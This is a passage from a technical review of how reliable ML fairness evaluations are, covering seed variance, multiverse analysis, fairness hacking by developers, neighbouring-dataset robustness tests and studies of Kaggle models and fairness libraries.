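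Scoring both programs on the same applicants is more precise, because only people whose decisions change affect the comparison. Suppose the new program approves three more qualified women than the old one, which raises their approval rate by 0.06. If it approves three women whom the old program rejected and changes no other decisions for qualified women, the standard error of the increase is 0.034. If it approves ten such women but rejects seven whom the old program approved, the standard error is 0.08. Chance could explain the increase in either case. To reduce the standard error of the women's approval rate to 0.01, the bank would need records of about 2,400 qualified women.

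Sampling error also makes absolute gaps look too large on average. If a program has a true EOD of zero and each measurement has a standard error of 0.08, the measured values fall on both sides of zero, but their absolute values average about 0.06. Averaging absolute gaps over small test sets can therefore show unfairness where there is none.

### Retraining the same program

Training a neural network adds more randomness, because the program usually picks the starting weights and the order of the training records at random. Programmers can make both repeatable by setting a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained 27 versions of image classifiers 16 times each with the same data, code and seed, and still got different models. Of the 27 versions, 22 used methods for reducing bias. The differences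 came from the software, which can add numbers in a different order each time it runs on parallel processors. This changes the rounding slightly, and the small differences can grow during training.

The effect varied widely between classifiers. For one, the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points, while for another it varied by less than 0.1 points. One program would have passed a fairness test with a 20% limit in one run (17.9%) and failed it in another (20.4%).

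Single runs can also make a harmful method look helpful. In one pair of runs, measured bias was 6.1% with a method for reducing bias and 7.8% with ordinary training. Over 16 runs, it averaged 8.7% with the method and 7.4% with ordinary training. An unlucky choice of runs could have reversed the conclusion in this way in 14 of the 154 comparisons. Qian and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on fairness in neural networks and found that only about a third used more than one training run per model.

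Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effects of starting weights and data order. They trained a small network 50 times in each setting, on two census datasets and CelebA. On the income data, when they fixed the data order and varied the starting weights, AOD rose and fell almost together across the runs, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they fixed the starting weights and varied the data order, the correlation was only 0.04.

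The order matters because the last batches of records have a strong effect on the finished model. Predictions for women with high incomes, the rarest combination of sex and outcome in the data, were the least stable late in training. Ganesh and colleagues could control the gap by rearranging the records for one final pass. AOD fell to about the level that specialised methods achieve when the last batches contained equal numbers of women with high and low incomes. It rose when they contained three low-earning women for every high-earning one. Data order may therefore cause a fairness bug, and a programmer is unlikely to suspect it.

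They also suggest measuring this variation with less computation by scoring one model after each of its last 200 passes through the data. The resulting spread of AOD closely matched the spread across 200 separate training runs. But they used the same train-test split throughout, so this method doesn't measure how much the results depend on who is in the data.

A program can also give identical results on every run and still leave the true gap uncertain. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a correction to an early-warning system's predictions with 20 seeds, and the error rates for men and women never changed. If the bank's program were equally stable, 20 runs would still give results for only the same 50 qualified women.

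### Predictions that amount to a coin toss

A program's overall EOD can be stable even if individual decisions are not. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by drawing 101 random samples from the same training data, allowing repeats, and training a model on each. They then calculated each person's self-consistency, the probability that two of these models agree about that person:

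Self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that predict each outcome. If 90 of the 101 models predict that a defendant will reoffend and 11 predict the opposite, the result is 0.80. A split of 51 to 50 gives 0.495, which means the prediction depends almost entirely on which model the court uses.

With random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of the defendants had a self-consistency of about 0.5. Self-consistency was almost the same across the racial groups compared, so a test of group fairness would not reveal this inconsistency.

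Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by vote, but made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. In most of their experiments, error rates were nearly equal across groups. On COMPAS, for example, false positive rates differed by 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points. The Adult data were an exception, as false negative rates for men and women differed by 4.1 to 5.8 points after voting. They conclude that much of the unfairness in published experiments comes from testing only a few models.

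There is strong evidence that individual predictions can be arbitrary, but the conclusion about fairness needs more caution. The scores after voting exclude everyone for whom the models made no prediction, which could be almost half the defendants with random forests on COMPAS. This exclusion can't explain the whole result, because single logistic regressions on COMPAS already had an average difference of only 2.1 points. But that figure compares white defendants with all others combined, and SPD could still be large even if error rates were equal.

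### Deciding how many runs are enough

If a measure has a standard deviation of σ between runs, two runs of the same program will differ by less than 2.77σ about 95% of the time. A larger difference between runs of two programs suggests that the programs really differ. To detect a true difference of d with 80% probability, a tester needs about 16σ²/d² runs of each program. For example, if EOD has a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 36 runs of each program.

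*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies these rules to speech models. One comparison of ethnic groups needed five runs per model, while one of accents needed 94, which is more than anyone will train, according to the paper. The estimates are rough because they rely on standard deviations from only six runs.

More runs don't remove the sampling error in the test data, so a tester also needs a confidence interval. The tester can get one by drawing thousands of random samples from the test records, again allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap each time. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) drew 10,000 such samples from 1,000 test documents and repeated the experiment with five seeds. It found no change in fairness that was consistently distinguishable from zero across the seeds.

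Intervals also help when groups differ in size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) argues that a fixed tolerance is unreliable for small groups. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a fixed tolerance flagged one small group in about half of 20 random splits, while a test based on intervals found no violation in any of them. The group had too few people to establish a violation, so the model may still have treated it unfairly.

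### Picking the best of many results

As with Parfait-ML's shared validation set, choosing the lowest of many scores favours configurations that scored low by chance, and the apparent improvement grows with the number tried. Suppose every configuration has a true gap of 0.10, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the smallest measured gap will be about 0.07 among 10 configurations, 0.05 among 100 and 0.035 among 1,000. With 1,000 configurations, the programmer would appear to have removed about two thirds of the gap, even though the chosen configuration is no fairer than the rest.

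Scoring every configuration on the same people usually makes the exaggeration smaller than this. Ganesh and colleagues found that the best AOD improved as they searched more saved versions of the same network, though some of those versions may actually be fairer.

### Training a model for every combination

Researchers use multiverse analysis to test whether an effect depends on the other choices in a program, which repeated runs of the same program cannot show. They list the reasonable options for each choice and run the analysis with every combination. Psychologists developed the method after many published findings failed to replicate.

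Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, did this for a program that predicts who has public health insurance. The data come from a US census survey and cover people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. The program involves nine choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Columns left out | None, race, sex, or both |
| Racial groups left out of training | None, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" |
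| Scaling | No or yes |
| Age | Exact, ten-year bands, or three or four equal-sized groups |
| Income | Exact, $10,000 bands, or three or four equal-sized groups |
| Encoding of ordered categories | Separate columns or integers |
| Training algorithm | Logistic regression, elastic net (a regression with a penalty on large weights), random forest, or gradient boosting |
| Stratification, which keeps proportions equal in the training and test data | None, by outcome, by race, or by both |
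| Cutoff for predicting "not insured" | A fixed score of 0.5, or the lowest 10% or 25% of scores |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 61,440 combinations, each with its own model. Simson and colleagues measured fairness with the equalized odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate.

The scores covered the whole possible range, from 0 to 1. Fairness was only weakly related to accuracy (a correlation of 0.15 with F1), so many models with similar accuracy had very different gaps. Some models had an F1 of zero, which means they correctly identified no insured people.

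To find out which choices mattered, they divided the variance of the scores among the nine choices and their interactions. An interaction is the part of an effect that depends on another choice. Suppose four programs have these gaps:

| | Fixed cutoff | Lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No stratification | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Stratified by outcome | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The average is 0.20 in every row and column, so neither choice has an effect on average, and the interaction explains all the variance. A programmer who starts at the top left and changes either choice alone reduces the gap by 0.20, but changing both leaves it at 0.30.

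The real results had a similar interaction. Stratification explained 37.5% of the variance, its interaction with the cutoff 31.3%, and the cutoff alone 8.1%. Each of the other 508 possible effects explained less than 1%. When the split was stratified by outcome, the 10% cutoff gave the least fair models, but with any other stratification it gave the fairest on average.

Stratification has a surprisingly large effect, since it only changes who goes into the training and test data. Sampling error could partly explain this. The smallest racial group makes up about 0.01% of the data, so its test results may depend on very few people. If a group has three insured people in the test data and a true positive rate of 0.60, its measured rate has a 28% chance of being exactly 0 or 1. Because the fairness measure uses the largest difference between any two groups, one such group can determine the score.

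Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five seeds and got very similar results. This doesn't rule out sampling error, because each stratification option produces a different test set with every seed, and the sets could differ by chance each time. Checking whether the same option gives the largest gaps with every seed would be a better test.

Scaling, encoding and the training algorithm could still do harm despite their small shares of the variance. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, a choice that explained 0.5% of the variance would typically move the gap by about 0.02. The analysis used default hyperparameters throughout, so it provides no evidence about tree depth or leaf size.

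### Fairness hacking

A developer can also make a model look fairer without changing it, by evaluating it in several ways and reporting only the most favourable result, or by switching to another fairness measure. Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking, by analogy with "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

Combining racial groups can hide a gap between them. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.80 for white people, 0.90 for Asian people and 0.60 for Black people, so the largest difference is 0.30. If the developer combines equal numbers of Asian and Black people into a "minority" group, that group's rate is 0.75, and the difference between it and the rate for white people is only 0.05.

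Simson and colleagues evaluated each of the 61,440 models in 28 ways. They compared the racial groups separately or as majority and minority, kept certain groups in the test data or dropped them, and used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest fairness scores differed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation but 0, the best possible score, in another.

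Very small groups probably also cause some of this spread. A developer who drops a group of three people may be removing noise or hiding discrimination, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the results of every evaluation so readers can see whether the reported one is unusual.

### Preprocessing defaults in fairness research

Researchers can influence their results in the same way without intending to. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) reviewed 280 experiments in 142 papers. For half of the experiments that predicted an outcome, neither the paper nor its code made clear which columns the model used. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race in COMPAS, 38 deleted some racial groups, 20 merged them, and only one kept the data as they were.

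The review also casts doubt on many German Credit results. Ten of the 22 papers that used this dataset reported results by sex, but the dataset doesn't contain enough information to determine each person's sex. The same problem affects the German Credit results by sex from Biswas and Rajan, Parfait-ML and other studies described earlier, but not the results by age.

In a test on the Bank Marketing data, the researchers reproduced seven versions of the dataset from nine papers and trained 13 models on each. They ranked the models and compared the rankings between versions, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.747 for F1 but only 0.04 for the equalized odds difference. Some versions used age as the protected attribute and others used job or marital status, so close agreement between the fairness rankings was unlikely. Still,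 two research teams could both report testing fairness on "Bank Marketing" and recommend opposite models.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, present FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that prepares them in a standard way. By default, the software fills missing numbers with the median and missing categories with a placeholder, and turns each category into its own column. The paper describes these defaults as "not intended as universally correct", and users can change them.

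The experiments combined the datasets with different protected attributes to create 136 tasks. On each task, the researchers tested seven methods for reducing bias and an ordinary logistic regression, with five seeds and splits, or 5,440 models in total. The methods often changed fairness or accuracy by 0.01 or less, and their ranking varied so much between tasks that none was consistently best.

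These experiments all used the same preprocessing defaults, so they show how much results vary between datasets but not how much the defaults affect those results. Shared defaults make papers easier to compare, but they can also leave the same problem undetected in every paper. For example, the tested methods need protected attributes with two values, so the software merged all minority groups into one, a practice that *Lazy Data Practices* criticises.

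### The cost, and who chooses the options

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of choices. If the loan program had eight choices with two options each, testing every combination on ten splits would take 2,560 runs. These would take 43 minutes at one second per run, or 107 days at one hour per run.

Using a random sample of combinations can reduce the computation needed. When Simson and colleagues used only 1% of their insurance models, or about 600, the importance scores had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full analysis. This correlation mostly reflects the few most important effects. The correlation between the rankings of all the effects was only 0.53, so a small sample is much less reliable for the minor effects.

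A more basic objection is that someone has to decide which options are reasonable, and this decision affects the results. If the insurance study had used only the fixed cutoff, the interaction that explained 31.3% of the variance couldn't have appeared. The study also included options that its authors condemn, such as removing small racial groups from the training data, because other researchers use them. Including such options can widen the range of scores beyond what defensible programs would produce.

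In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked 517 members of the public, mostly visitors to a music research website, to help make four choices in building an insurance model and four in evaluating it. About half chose to keep all racial groups in the training data. The second most popular answer was to keep only the data from white people, so a popular option isn't necessarily an acceptable one. Participants were almost evenly split between two fairness measures, so the researchers reported both.

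## Tests of the findings on slightly altered datasets

Training a model for every combination of choices shows how much those choices matter on one dataset. Advice such as "avoid this feature selector" is useful only if it also holds for somewhat different data, such as next year's loan applicants. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several pieces of advice on "neighbouring datasets", which are artificial datasets that resemble a real one. They call a practice robust if it affects fairness in the same way on all of these datasets.

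### Causal graphs and undecided arrows

To create neighbours, Monjezi and colleagues first estimate how the real data arose. They draw the result as a causal graph, where each column is a point and an arrow from one column to another, such as from education to income, means that the first directly influences the second.

Algorithms can learn part of such a graph from data, but they can't determine an arrow's direction from a correlation alone. Suppose a dataset has 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the men and 20 of the women have technical jobs. A simulation could pick each person's sex first, with equal chances, then give technical jobs to 60% of the men and 20% of the women. It could also pick the job first, making 40% of jobs technical, then make men 75% of the people in technical jobs and a third of everyone else. Both simulations produce the four groups in the same proportions, so the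 data are consistent with either arrow.

The algorithms can infer the direction of some arrows from correlations in the data, and they leave the rest undecided. For example, if education and working hours both influence income but are otherwise unrelated, they will be uncorrelated in the full data but correlated among high earners, where people who work short hours tend to have more schooling. This pattern fits only if both arrows point into income.

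On the Adult data, the GES algorithm left the direction of two arrows undecided, which allows four different graphs. One of the two connects sex and occupation. Monjezi and colleagues accept both directions, and interpret an arrow from occupation to sex as jobs shaping how society perceives gender. But the Adult column records each person's sex, which their job does not change. Monjezi and colleagues compare this with the dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley, where researchers debated whether sex influenced admission decisions or the choice of programme, but both of those arrows would point away from sex.

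### Searching for two datasets that disagree

The tool takes a dataset and a practice, and works in five steps.

1. It runs GES and two other algorithms, PC and SIMY, and lists every graph that fits the arrows they settled.
2. It fits a formula for each column. Weekly working hours, for example, follow a bell curve centred on a weighted sum of the columns that influence them. The data allow a range of weights, so the tool draws 1,000 versions of each graph.
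3. It generates artificial people from each version and discards those who are too unlike the real ones, judged by their distance from the nearest of 100 clusters of real records.
4. It trains models with and without the practice on the artificial data, and records the change in EOD.
5. It searches for two datasets on which the practice has opposite effects, starting each round from the weights that produced the largest difference so far. It stops when it finds such a pair, typically after about five minutes, or after four hours without one.

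Monjezi and colleagues used Adult, COMPAS, Bank Marketing and three datasets on law students, school pupils and heart patients. They trained logistic regressions, decision trees and support vector machines, and repeated the experiments 30 times.

In one example from the Adult dataset, the arrow pointed from sex to occupation. Dropping working hours and marital status raised EOD by 0.15, while dropping education, relationship and age lowered it by up to 0.13. With the arrow reversed, every removal tested lowered EOD.

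### Feature selection and the protected attribute

The tests covered three of scikit-learn's feature selectors. SelectKBest kept at least half the columns, and SelectPercentile kept the top 10%. SelectFpr kept every column whose association with the outcome was statistically significant at the 5% level. Biswas and Rajan's earlier experiments had suggested that the first two increase unfairness and the third does not.

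The table shows the change in EOD for logistic regression on the two neighbouring datasets that the search found. The scores are absolute values, so a positive change means a larger gap between groups.

| Dataset | SelectKBest | SelectFpr | SelectPercentile | Dropping the protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +0.23 / −0.08 | +0.10 / −0.01 | +0.29 / −0.44 | −0.01 / −0.47 |
| COMPAS | +0.06 / −0.04 | +0.05 / −0.03 | +0.08 / −0.07 | −0.02 / −0.12 |
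| Bank Marketing | +0.29 / −0.01 | +0.06 / −0.01 | +0.96 / −0.06 | 0.00 / −0.36 |
| Law students | +0.05 / −0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 | +0.06 / −0.02 | −0.04 / −0.10 |
| School pupils | +0.01 / −0.02 | +0.03 / −0.02 | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| Heart patients | +0.10 / −0.14 | +0.10 / −0.14 | +0.06 / −0.33 | −0.18 / −0.55 |

In all six cases, SelectKBest and SelectPercentile widened the gap on one neighbour and narrowed it on the other, although some of these changes were tiny. SelectFpr looks steadier, and Monjezi and colleagues describe it as more robust. This may be because it drops hardly any columns, since even a weak association is statistically significant with thousands of rows. Its advantage over SelectKBest is also mostly limited to logistic regression. With the other two algorithms, neither selector changed EOD by more than 0.03, except for decision trees on COMPAS.

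SelectPercentile is an extreme test because it keeps only 10% of the columns, which is one of the ten in this version of Adult. When it lowered EOD by 0.44, it also lowered F1 by 0.50. The paper sets a limit of 0.05 on the loss of accuracy or F1, but several rows of its results exceed that limit, and any smaller fairness gap in those rows may only reflect a weaker model.

The advice to drop the protected attribute worked better than the paper's text suggests. For logistic regression, dropping it never increased EOD, though it lowered F1 on the Adult dataset by 0.22 for one neighbour and 0.65 for the other. The advice failed for decision trees on Adult, where dropping the attribute raised EOD by 0.06 for one neighbour and lowered it by 0.06 for the other.

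For Adult, the text reports a decrease of 0.13 and an increase of 0.09 with almost no change in F1, but no pair in the main results table matches these figures. For SelectPercentile on Bank Marketing, the text reports an increase of 0.15 and a decrease of 0.36 and gives the difference as 0.21, but it is actually 0.51. The table lists +0.96 and −0.06. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

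Monjezi and colleagues also applied the same practices to the original datasets. EOD changed by at most 0.05, except that dropping the sex feature from the Adult dataset lowered it by 0.09. They conclude that testing without causal graphs makes practices look more robust than they are.

That comparison is between an ordinary result and the extremes of a long search, which can be large by chance alone. If a practice had no effect and the measured changes in EOD had a standard deviation of 0.03, the largest increase and the largest decrease among 1,000 datasets would both be about 0.10. The 30 repetitions guard against this only if each one draws new data from the chosen pair of graphs. A fairer control would run an equally long search over random samples of the original rows. If the results from those samples differed as much as the neighbours' results do, the causal graphs would have added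 nothing.

### Shifted rates of favourable outcomes

The bank's repayment rate may change from year to year even if the applicants' recorded attributes stay the same. Monjezi and colleagues simulated such a shift by adding a random amount to each artificial person's probability of a favourable outcome. They cite census data in which the share of people earning over $50,000 rose from 30% in 2015 to 39% in 2016. Incomes rarely rise that fast, so the two samples probably differ in other ways too.

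All four practices could now raise EOD for logistic regression on most datasets. Dropping the protected attribute, which had not raised EOD on any neighbour before, raised it by up to 0.24 on Adult, 0.16 on the heart data and 0.12 on Bank Marketing. SelectFpr again had little effect on EOD on four of the six datasets but raised it by 0.12 on the heart data.

The paper calls this a shift in outcome rates alone, but its formula also changes how income relates to the other columns. If only the rate changed, everyone's odds would change by the same factor. Multiplying the odds by 1.5, for example, raises a 60% chance of a high income to 69% and a 2% chance to 3%. The formula instead adds percentage points. Adding nine to both chances also raises the first to 69%, but it raises the second to 11%. This creates many high earners whose other columns suggest low incomes, which makes the altered data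 a harder test of a practice than a simple change in rates would be.

### Methods that adjust finished predictions

Two further practices alter a model's predictions after training. Threshold Optimizer gives each group its own cut-off for approval. Calibrated Equalized Odds reduces differences in error rates while trying to keep the predicted probabilities accurate within each group. Monjezi and colleagues tested both on five datasets with three training algorithms. They found Threshold Optimizer robust in five of the 15 cases and Calibrated Equalized Odds in two.

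These counts match a rule that the changes in EOD on the two neighbours must be within 0.05 of each other and within 0.05 of zero. A method that has no effect on EOD therefore counts as robust. Threshold Optimizer's five successes all involve small changes, between −0.02 and +0.03. Calibrated Equalized Odds counts as failing for a decision tree on the law school data, even though it lowered EOD on both neighbours, by 0.02 and 0.17.

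A bank would care more about whether the method ever makes a model less fair. Threshold Optimizer increased EOD on at least one neighbour in all 15 cases, and Calibrated Equalized Odds did so in 12. These results are more worrying than the paper's own counts, although the search was designed to find bad cases and many of the increases are small.

### Whether any hyperparameter matters everywhere

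In 2022, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues concluded from the Parfait-ML searches that some hyperparameters systematically affect fairness across datasets and protected attributes. The 2026 paper, which shares four authors with the 2022 work, found no evidence of universally fair or unfair hyperparameters. Its introduction contradicts this finding by stating that the hyperparameters of logistic regression "remain robust" when the causal graph changes slightly, but its detailed results support the finding.

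For those results, Monjezi and colleagues ran Parfait-ML on logistic regression and selected 500 configurations. They used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs, to find the four hyperparameters that most influenced fairness on each of two neighbours of each dataset. On Adult, the four were solver, C, l1_ratio and dual on one neighbour, and tol, fit_intercept, intercept_scaling and max_iteration on the other. Over the six datasets, fit_intercept was in the top four on five of the first neighbours but only one of the second.

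The six pairs of lists share only four entries in total. If each list were four hyperparameters chosen at random from the nine that appear, the pairs would share about 11. This lower overlap suggests that the search picked pairs because they disagreed, so the lists exaggerate how much the important hyperparameters usually change. A ranking by importance also doesn't show the direction of each effect. A hyperparameter can fall from fourth place to fifth while its recommended value still reduces EOD.

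The results do conflict on one hyperparameter, the solver, which appeared in nearly all of the 2022 explanations for logistic regression but in only two of these 12 lists. As the earlier accuracy figures suggested, the 2022 effect may have come from solvers that stopped before they finished. If so, it was a fault in particular training runs, and there is no reason to expect it on other data.

The 2022 and 2026 results do not yet conflict for random forests and decision trees, because the 2026 hyperparameter analysis covers neither algorithm. The strongest 2022 results concerned these algorithms' minimum leaf size and the number of columns each split may consider. The argument that large leaves force small groups to share predictions with other people also doesn't depend on the direction of any arrow. A direct test would train forests with small and large leaves on many neighbouring datasets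 and count how often the large leaves widen the gap.

When Robles Herrera and colleagues used hyperparameters to predict AOD within a single year of census data, the R² was at least 0.84 for decision trees and forests in each of three years. Most of these predictions failed in another year, but a longer gap between years didn't always make them worse. For forests with sex as the protected attribute, a predictor based on 2014 data failed for 2015, while one based on 2015 data reached an R² of 0.65 for 2018. Hyperparameters therefore affect the fairness of trees and forests in a regular way within each dataset, but the size of the effect may not carry over to another dataset.

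Tan and colleagues found that the effect of batch size on the fairness of image models can change direction between datasets. As batch size grew, the equalized odds measure tended to fall on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, but to rise on two sets of skin images.

### Whether a neighbouring dataset is a fair test

In the example of the 200 men and women, both directions of the arrow produced exactly the same data, which raises a problem for the whole method. If the fitted formulas could reproduce the real data exactly, all the graphs that the algorithm leaves open would generate identical datasets, apart from chance, and no practice could hold on one and fail on another. The differences must have other sources, such as formulas that fit better in one direction than the other, different draws of the weights, or the discarding of unrealistic people.

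In the feature-selection results, the two neighbours often have the same arrows and differ only in their weights, as they do in every SelectFpr result. The experiments therefore test whether advice holds under small changes in the strength of relationships more than whether it holds under a different causal structure. Testing changes in strength is still useful because relationships change in strength over time.

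The formulas are also a source of error, and Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that their linear models may be too simple. Income, for example, tends to rise with age and then level off or fall around retirement, which a single weight for age cannot describe. The filter in step 3 accepted 92% to 98% of real people but, on average, only 17% to 65% of those generated from GES graphs, depending on the dataset. Random weights did far worse, so the fitted graphs capture some of the real relationships in the data, but most of the artificial heart patients were too unlike real ones to use. Discarding people can also create new correlations, just as looking only at high earners made schooling and working hours appear related.

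The other assumption is that no unrecorded cause influences two columns. Suppose parents' wealth raises both education and income, but the dataset omits it. The fitted graph would then attribute some of wealth's effect on income to education. It could still generate realistic records, because the correlation is right, but it could wrongly predict what happens when one part of the graph changes.

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran PC, GES and FCI on the Adult dataset. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect routes. GES also found a route from sex to income, but none from race. FCI, which allows for hidden causes, found a definite route to income from only one of the four personal characteristics examined, marital status. The researchers warn against treating a missing arrow as proof that race does not affect income, since the result depends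 on the algorithm and on which columns the dataset contains.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) tested four algorithms on heart failure data, and each found only six to ten of the 27 links in a benchmark graph. When the researchers replaced the benchmark graph with one that FCI had learned, they also got a different account of where unfairness in the same data came from. If Monjezi and colleagues' method missed a link between sex and occupation, its artificial data could understate how much occupation reveals about sex. Dropping the sex column would then look more effective than it is.

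No choice of graph can correct measurement bias in the original data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) examined 14 benchmark datasets that involve a concrete decision and found at least one of three kinds of measurement bias in every dataset, and all three in 60%. A neighbouring dataset built from wrongly recorded outcomes reproduces the errors, so a practice can be robust on every neighbouring dataset and still fail for real people.

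The method is defensible because software testers routinely look for inputs that break a program, and one realistic failure refutes the claim that a practice always works. But the bank also needs to know how often a practice fails. This search counts a practice that helps on 990 of 1,000 neighbouring datasets as a failure, just like one that helps on 500. Reporting the share of neighbouring datasets on which each practice reduced the gap would distinguish the two, and the tool already generates the datasets needed to calculate that share.

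### Results from other places, years and tasks

Tests on real data from different places and years avoid the doubts raised by artificial data. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained income models on 80,000 people from California, chose hyperparameters using three other states, and tested the models on 11 more, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. Models built with two common approaches, adding a fairness requirement to training and adjusting predictions afterwards, exceeded the target gap in every test state. Their gaps also varied more with the state's racial make-up than those of a method designed for such shifts. Shifty, another method built for shifted data, lost up to 0.3 in accuracy on Adult and stayed near 0.5 on COMPAS.

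Time can have a similar effect. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed random forests that predict deaths, readmissions and pneumonia after surgery in hospitals for US veterans. The researchers trained the models on 2013 data and measured the gaps by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using 1.7 million operations in all. The gaps drifted in both the original models and versions that the researchers kept updating to maintain overall performance. When the gaps were changing, an update sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made it worse.

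Comparisons across tasks also suggest that results depend on the dataset. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) found no method for reducing bias that was best on every dataset. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) drew causal graphs of how such methods affect different measures, for three datasets with two protected attributes each. Any two of the six graphs shared only 30% to 50% of their links. Some of that disagreement may come from the unreliable algorithms that learn such graphs, but the direct comparisons of methods don't use those algorithms.

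The FairGround experiments offer a partial explanation. Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict from a dataset's properties how well each of seven methods would work. The accuracy with which the other columns predict the protected attribute was important for all seven methods, while the difference between groups in the rate of favourable outcomes was critical for some and negligible for others. A programmer can measure both properties before applying advice based on another dataset. If occupation and working hours predict an applicant's sex much better in the bank's data than in that dataset, the bank has a specific reason to test the advice again.

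## Evidence from published code, practitioners and deployed systems

The experiments described so far show how a preprocessing step or hyperparameter can affect fairness, but they give little idea of how often programmers make harmful choices in ordinary work, or whether they notice. To find out, researchers have examined published code, asked language models to write ML programs, and interviewed developers. Journalists and others have also investigated deployed systems.

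### Forty popular models from Kaggle

Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, measured the fairness of 40 models shared on Kaggle. They started with 440 programs for German Credit, Adult and Bank Marketing and kept those with a predictive model, at least five votes from other users and an accuracy of at least 65%. They then took the eight with the most votes for each dataset. They added eight programs for each of two competitions whose data include sex. One uses the Titanic passenger list, and the other, Home Credit, uses a large set of loan applications.

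The study reports that all 40 models are biased, but it counts any nonzero value of a fairness metric as bias, which almost no useful model could avoid, so the size of the gaps is more informative. The table leaves out Home Credit because several rows of the study's results for it seem to be in the wrong columns.

| Data and attribute | Accuracy | SPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 0.69 to 0.76 | −0.12 to 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.01 |
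| Adult, race | 0.85 to 0.87 | −0.10 to −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.00 to 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.09 |
| Titanic, sex | 0.80 to 0.83 | −0.81 to −0.64 | −0.73 to −0.56 |

The gaps differ much more between Titanic and the other datasets than between models for the same dataset. Models for the same dataset have similar gaps partly because the researchers replaced most of each program's own preprocessing with one shared version per dataset, to make the models comparable. The study therefore tests people's choices of algorithm and hyperparameters, but mostly not how they cleaned their data. The two researchers' 2021 experiments, which used some of the same Kaggle models, cover preprocessing.

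Biswas and Rajan traced four differences between models to particular choices. The first was between two random forests for German Credit, each tuned by hyperparameter search. One search optimized for recall, the share of good risks that the model approves, and the other for precision, the share of approved applicants who are good risks. The forest tuned for recall had an SPD of 0.002 and an EOD of zero, compared with −0.083 and −0.023 for the forest tuned for precision.

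But a model can achieve perfect recall by approving every applicant, and this one apparently came close to doing that. If 68.7% of applicants are good risks, approving every applicant gives an accuracy of 0.687 and an F1 of 0.814, which are exactly the scores in the paper. Tuning for recall increases the number of good risks the model approves, contrary to the paper's explanation that it reduces that number.

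The same arithmetic undermines the paper's finding that adversarial debiasing made German Credit models fairer without hurting their performance. Adversarial debiasing trains a model while a second model tries to guess the protected attribute from its predictions. In five of the eight cases, SPD, EOD and AOD fell to exactly zero, and accuracy and F1 again match those of a model that approves everyone.

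The second difference is between two Home Credit models, only one of which used the class_weight option, which gives the rarer outcome more influence in training. The model with class_weight had an EOD of 0.065, in women's favour, while the other had an EOD of −0.016. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the option corrected the imbalance between men and women, but it weights training examples by outcome, regardless of sex. The model without it had an F1 of only 0.094, so it rarely identified the rarer outcome, and its results for men and women could differ little.

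They attribute a support vector machine's low SPD (0.003) on Bank Marketing to scaling. That model also had the lowest F1 of the eight, 0.175, and its EOD was further from zero than those of five of the other seven. In three of the four comparisons, the model that looked fairer also barely distinguished between people.

The fourth comparison is the most convincing. One XGBoost program for the Adult dataset left out years of education, presumably because another column records qualifications. Its predictions for similar people were 3.6 times as inconsistent as those of a program that kept the column. The programs also differed in learning rate and number of trees, but changing these had no effect on bias. This fits Zhang and Harman's finding that extra features tend to improve fairness.

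### How programmers use fairness libraries

Programmers can measure or reduce unfairness with ready-made libraries such as AIF360. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for programs that use any of 13 such libraries. They found 1,885 candidates and kept 204 that actually used one. About 71% were tutorials, exercises or other explorations of the libraries. The remaining 60 dealt with practical tasks such as approving credit or predicting which patients will stay in care.

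Two thirds of the 204 projects used a fairness library on the data, 63% around the training stage and 43% after evaluating the model. Many used one at several stages. This suggests that programmers who care about fairness work on it before the model is finished. But the researchers identified the stages partly by searching for keywords, and one of their examples of work on the data only used the library to convert a file, which they acknowledge has no effect on fairness.

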